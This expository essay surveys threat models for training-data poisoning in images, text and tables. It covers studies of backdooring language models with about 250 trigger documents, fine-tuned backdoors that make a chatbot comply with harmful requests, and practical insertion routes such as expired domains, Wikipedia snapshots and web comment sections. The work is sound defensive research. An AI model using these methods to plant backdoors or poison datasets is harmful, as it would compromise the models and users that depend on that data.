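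The definition also produces some odd results because it classifies attacks by how the attacker made the picture, so two identical pictures could end up in different categories. Wu and colleagues define their one-pixel attack as a search with an ℓ0 limit of one pixel, so it arguably counts as restricted, but Kim and Sandoval-Segura list it among the unbounded methods. If someone brightens a picture by four steps with a photo editor, no norm limited the edit, although the result lies well inside the 8/255 ball.

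The third condition is more useful because researchers can test it. Fazlija and colleagues recruited 346 people online, and each rated 50 real images and 50 altered ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They tested six published attacks and set Δ to 0.2.

| Attack | Main kind of change | Altered images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | −1.06 | 0.92 |
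| cAdv | colour | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | made with an image generator | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | made with an image generator | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | made with an image generator | −1.16 | 0.72 |

All six attacks failed. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.1 points, more than five times the tolerance. This is a serious correction to earlier papers, which had described such attacks as imperceptible. Other claims that an unrestricted poison is invisible deserve similar scepticism.

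The result doesn't transfer directly to poisons. The attacks had to fool a network that had already been through adversarial training, which probably forced them to make cruder changes, whereas a poisoner doesn't face a finished network. The participants had also just practised on examples of edited images. Most importantly, they judged whether a picture looked modified, while a reviewer of training data mostly needs to know whether it is usable and has the right label. A slight blur in a photo of a dog or a logo on a rucksack can be plainly visible without giving the reviewer a reason to reject the picture. Participants in the logo study did make that kind of decision, and they accepted most of the poisons.

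Software can't yet replace the human raters. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic quality scores, Natural Color Fool scored best, although people had found its images the most obviously altered. GPT-4o was a better guide, flagging around 90% of the images from four of the attacks, but only 29% of those from AdvPP.

Each family of attacks has a setting that could serve as a budget, such as the maximum size of the small weights in CUDA's filters, the strength of a warp or the area of a logo. These limits are as exact as ε and could be used to compare two blurring attacks fairly, but not to compare a blur with a logo. Human ratings could compare the two because they put every kind of change on one scale, but Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study costs about £215, and a researcher would need a new study for every attack and setting.

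## What can attackers change in practice?

Studies of image poisoning usually assume that the attacker can edit some of the images in a finished dataset, but few real attackers are in that position. Someone who has broken into a company's storage can replace a file as easily as edit it. An outsider is more likely to add their own records, run a website that a dataset links to, or do the labelling.

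| Attacker | What they can change | What they can't change | How to measure their power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-ball attacker | each value in chosen examples, by up to ε | labels | ε and the number of examples |
| Contributor of new records | everything in their own records | other people's records | number of records |
| Owner of a website that a dataset links to | whole images | captions stored in the dataset | number of images |
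| Commenter on other people's web pages | a few sentences per page | the rest of the page | number of comments that reach the training data |
| Labelling contractor | labels | inputs | number of labels |
| Someone who picks which genuine records to use | the selection | inputs and labels | share of records picked |

Only the norm-ball attacker's power depends on ε. The others may choose to make small changes, but nothing about their access forces them to.

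### Why text has no pixel budget

In a picture, a red value of 100 looks nearly the same as 101. Text has no comparable scale. A language model's tokenizer splits text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and gives each one a number, but tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may be unrelated.

Counting edits doesn't capture changes in meaning much better. Adding "not" to "the medicine is safe for children" reverses the meaning with one edit, while rewriting it as "young patients can take this drug without risk" changes every word but keeps roughly the same meaning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of inserting the word "no".

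Researchers could instead apply a norm to word embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words. But an attacker has to submit actual words, and almost no points near one word's embedding correspond to another word. If the attacker writes a document from scratch, there is also no original to compare it with.

The review covers 65 papers and sorts what they measure into several groups:

- **Efficiency** is how much of the data the attacker must poison for a given success rate, usually stated as a poison fraction.
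- **Clean labels** mean the same as for images. Attackers try to keep a text's label true by swapping in synonyms or rephrasing sentences. Researchers could check this by asking people to label the poisons again, but papers tend to treat it as a yes-or-no property of the method.
- **Input stealthiness** covers fluency, grammar and preserved meaning, and whether a person or a program would pick out the text as odd.
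- **Model stealthiness** is whether a defender can find traces of the attack in the trained model.
- **Persistence** is whether the attack survives further training or a defence.

Researchers don't yet agree on what "stealthy" means. Some use it for attacks whose poisons are hard to detect, and others for attacks that need few poisons.

Fluency is the closest equivalent in text to an image's perceptual score, and it has similar weaknesses. ONION, a widely tested filter, deletes words whose removal makes a text more fluent, so it catches nonsense words inserted into a sentence. Nearly all the attacks tested against it in the reviewed papers still worked, often because the trigger was a grammatical phrase or a style of writing.

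Requiring clean labels restricts attackers who poison text, much as a small ε restricts those who poison images. In one attack that the review describes, the attacker reached a 90% success rate by poisoning 0.145% of the data when the labels could be false, but had to poison 1.5% when they had to be correct.

None of these scores defines an exact set of permitted datasets the way a norm ball does. The easiest of the certificates described earlier to apply to text are therefore those that depend only on the number of poisoned examples.

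### How many documents does an attacker need?

When attackers write whole documents, the obvious measure of their power is how many they get into the training data. Earlier research on language models expressed this as a share of the data, such as 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed share, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text and the attacker has to add proportionally more documents.

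Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the joint study by Anthropic and two British institutes that ITPro described. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

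A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered the text noticeably degraded if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The attack didn't succeed with 100 documents.

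| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share of the text in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The experiment rules out the idea that success depends on the share of poisoned documents. If it did, the largest model would have needed more than 2,000 of them, since 100 weren't enough for the smallest. But the number needed may not be exactly constant. The threshold was somewhere between 100 and 250 at every size, so it could have doubled between the smallest and largest models without the researchers noticing.

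Two more sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many into the same training step, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

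In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already trained as a chatbot, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples they needed changed little when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's public service.

These results are for simple behaviours (gibberish and a change of language), and a more complicated one might need more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened.

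Later work suggests that these limits matter. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor for a more complicated behaviour can survive later training on clean data. But with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of test prompts in a single run.

The poison fraction is still a sensible measure when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that a model's perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the fraction, with an exponent that depends on the model's size and how long it has trained.

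Anyone who opened one of the poisoned documents in the main experiment would have seen it break off into nonsense, but nobody reads all 260 billion tokens of training data. A threat model that limits how far each document may differ from a real one would have excluded this attack from study without making it harder to carry out.

### How much of a web-scale dataset could an outsider control?

The figure of 250 is worrying only if outsiders can get that many documents into a training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note that a vast literature assumes the attacker can modify the data, and they examined whether anyone really could.

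Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, partly because storing copies of the images would be expensive and legally risky. Developers download the images, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what developers download from it. In 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, were on expired domains, as were 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of face photographs from 2010. By one calculation, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

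An attacker who did this could replace each image with any other but couldn't change its caption. To test whether this would be enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches images with text. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted 60% of the time. When they instead tried to make a safety filter classify a chosen image as indecent, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

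Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep any vandalism present when they are taken. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates from records of past edits that malicious changes timed just before a snapshot could have reached it in 6.5% of English articles, with a median of 8.2% for other languages. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they think such high rates are unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals.

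Neither attacker would need to keep the changes within ε. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacks on datasets that nobody curates don't have to be hard to see.

Some of this is now out of date. The researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from each image file. If a downloaded file doesn't produce the listed code, the developer can discard it. The researchers also added this check as an option in the most popular download program. But three datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes when the researchers updated the paper.

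Requiring images to match their original hashes also wastes data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those files were unchanged. Websites had resized, recompressed or otherwise changed many of the others. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have lost about three fifths of the images that were still available.

Attackers may not need to own a website at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, an archive of the web that supplies much of the text in language-model training, and found comments on 3.4%. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those also survived the filters of one openly documented dataset.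 The chance that an attempt on a random page would reach the training data was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about one in 750. Getting 250 documents in would take nearly 200,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation. They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of that dataset, 0.067%. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds, because an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach 0.13% of it.

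Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on real websites, so they don't know how many comments spam protection would have stopped. The effects on finished models were modest. They poisoned small language models with comments that favoured one brand over a rival. When the poison made up 0.1% of the training text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary training to follow instructions, the difference fell to less than 3 points.

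What the attacker writes affects how much of it survives data processing. Some developers, for example, use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like the one Souly and colleagues studied, but kept about two thirds of the misleading claims. Believable sentences survive this kind of processing better than odd ones, regardless of their distance from the original text. Outsiders also place advertisements on other people's pages, but these never reached the training text because the plain text that the researchers extracted didn't include their content.

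### Attacks that change only labels

Companies often collect their own images and pay someone else to label them. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that this arrangement is vulnerable to backdoors, even though the contractor can't alter the images.

The contractor needs a feature that some of the images already have. If they label every photograph taken on a cloudy day "dog", the model may learn that clouds mean "dog", which would give the contractor a backdoor without having to make a trigger. In the paper's attack, the feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values in one corner of the picture. Networks can learn this feature easily, and a slight edit can add it to an image that lacks it.

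Since the training images don't change, the attack satisfies any perturbation budget on the training data, even ε = 0. The paper applies an ℓ2 limit only to the edit the attacker makes to an image once the model is in use. Some images have the feature naturally and need no edit.

If an attacker can change only labels, the natural measure of the attack is how many they change. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) define a dataset's robustness for a given test example as the smallest number of labels an attacker must change to make a linear classifier misclassify that example. In a set of thousands of handwritten digits, they found a 0 that a linear classifier could label "4" after two training labels changed.

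Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so the time needed can become impractical as the dataset grows. Gupta and colleagues therefore calculate a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the data into parts, find the smallest number of changes for each part and add these up. The total never exceeds the true number, because any set of changes that works for the whole dataset must also work for each part.

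Their definition requires only that some linear classifier fit the changed labels and get the test example wrong. The developer's training procedure might choose a different classifier, so changing two labels wouldn't necessarily have made the model misclassify that 0. The calculation can still help people who aren't worried about attackers. If a model rejects someone's loan application, the applicant could use it to find the few training labels the decision may have depended on and check whether they were right.

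### Why one ε makes little sense for a table

Tables often consist of numbers, so researchers can at least calculate a norm, but choosing ε is difficult. Take a loan applicant who is 40, earns £30,000 and has two children. An ℓ∞ budget of 1 would let an attacker change the age by up to one year, the income by up to one pound and the number of children by up to one.

Researchers usually put columns with different units on a common scale by standardising them, which means subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is £15,000 for income and 1 for number of children, a budget of ε = 0.1 allows a change of £1,500 in income or 0.1 in the number of children. But the number of children can only change by whole numbers. A few enormous incomes in the sample would increase the standard deviation, so the same ε would allow a larger change in income.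 Some columns are also much easier to falsify than others. An applicant may be able to exaggerate their income by a lot but be unable to change their date of birth by a day.

Columns can also depend on each other. CIC-IDS2017, a standard collection of network traffic records, has one column for the standard deviation of packet lengths and another for their variance, which is the square of the first. If the standard deviation goes from 100 to 110, the variance has to go from 10,000 to 12,100. An ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker move each column separately, so it contains many rows that no real traffic could produce.

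*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, November 2026) compared several kinds of attacker on this dataset and one other. (The researchers removed the two packet-length columns for a different reason: each was almost enough to predict the label by itself.) Tabular foundation models are pretrained systems that classify new rows by referring to labelled examples that the user supplies at the time, 2,000 of them in this study. Changing these examples isn't strictly training-data poisoning, because the model's parameters stay the same, but the examples serve much the same purpose as training data.

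| Attack on the 2,000 rows (CIC-IDS2017) | Rows affected | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a trigger and the label "benign" | 10 | 95.9% attack success | 99.7% attack success |
| Label malicious traffic "benign" | 20% setting | 98.9% accuracy | 88.2% accuracy |
| Pick genuine, correctly labelled rows | 400 | 99.6% accuracy | 99.7% accuracy |

Ten invented rows gave the attacker almost complete control over traffic with the trigger, while 400 carefully picked genuine rows did nothing. The attackers' freedom to invent data and assign labels mattered more than how many rows they affected. However, the trigger set some columns to ten standard deviations above average, so a simple check for outliers might have caught it. The researchers also tried only one way of picking genuine rows, choosing those closest to the opposite class.

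They used ε only for a separate attack on rows that the model was classifying, with budgets from 0.05 to 0.5 in standardised units. The attacker could change every column, and the researchers warn that the altered rows may not represent traffic that could occur. With a budget of 0.5, random noise fooled TabICL on CIC-IDS2017 almost as often as the optimised attack did, so that test barely distinguishes a skilled attacker from one who changes values at random.

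### What practitioners report

There is less evidence from industry than there is research on attacks. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the threat models of the six most studied attacks. All six threat models applied to some real systems, but research often assumed attackers had information they would rarely have in practice.

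That criticism applies to much of the norm-ball literature. The attackers it assumes often know a lot about the victim's network and training, but can change each colour value by only a few steps. A spammer or vandal is more likely to know little about the model but be free to submit almost anything.

In one of the best-documented real cases, groups of spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Elie Bursztein of Google, counts at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers were attacking the labels, and had no reason to limit themselves to small changes to existing emails.

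As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two datasets for images that had changed after a website got a new owner. The only suspicious case was a speculator who had bought a lapsed domain and served an advertisement in place of every picture. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because they checked only some of the websites in the larger dataset and their method would miss an attacker who already owned the website.

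### Where a small budget does fit

A limit on the size of the change makes sense for data owners who publish edited images, because they still want to use the pictures. Artists who use tools such as Glaze probably far outnumber attackers who secretly alter other people's photographs.

Small changes also make sense when someone will inspect the attacker's data. The 250 gibberish documents would be useless against a company that reads every example before fine-tuning a chatbot, and a stranger's face pasted into a medical scan wouldn't get past a radiologist. Carlini and colleagues accept that stealth matters for curated datasets. An attacker can't be sure how careful the inspection will be, so very small changes are a cautious choice even when larger ones would probably get through.

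Hashes that require an exact match reject every resized picture, so a developer who wants to keep those pictures has to use software that accepts files slightly different from the original. An attacker then has to stay within that tolerance. With the original images, a program could compare pixel values and enforce an ℓ∞ limit exactly. The defender would choose the limit, so nobody would have to guess what a person might notice. However, most web-scale image datasets don't include the originals. Developers could instead use perceptual hashes, which are designed to stay the same when a picture changes only slightly, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can make a poisoned image that gets past them.
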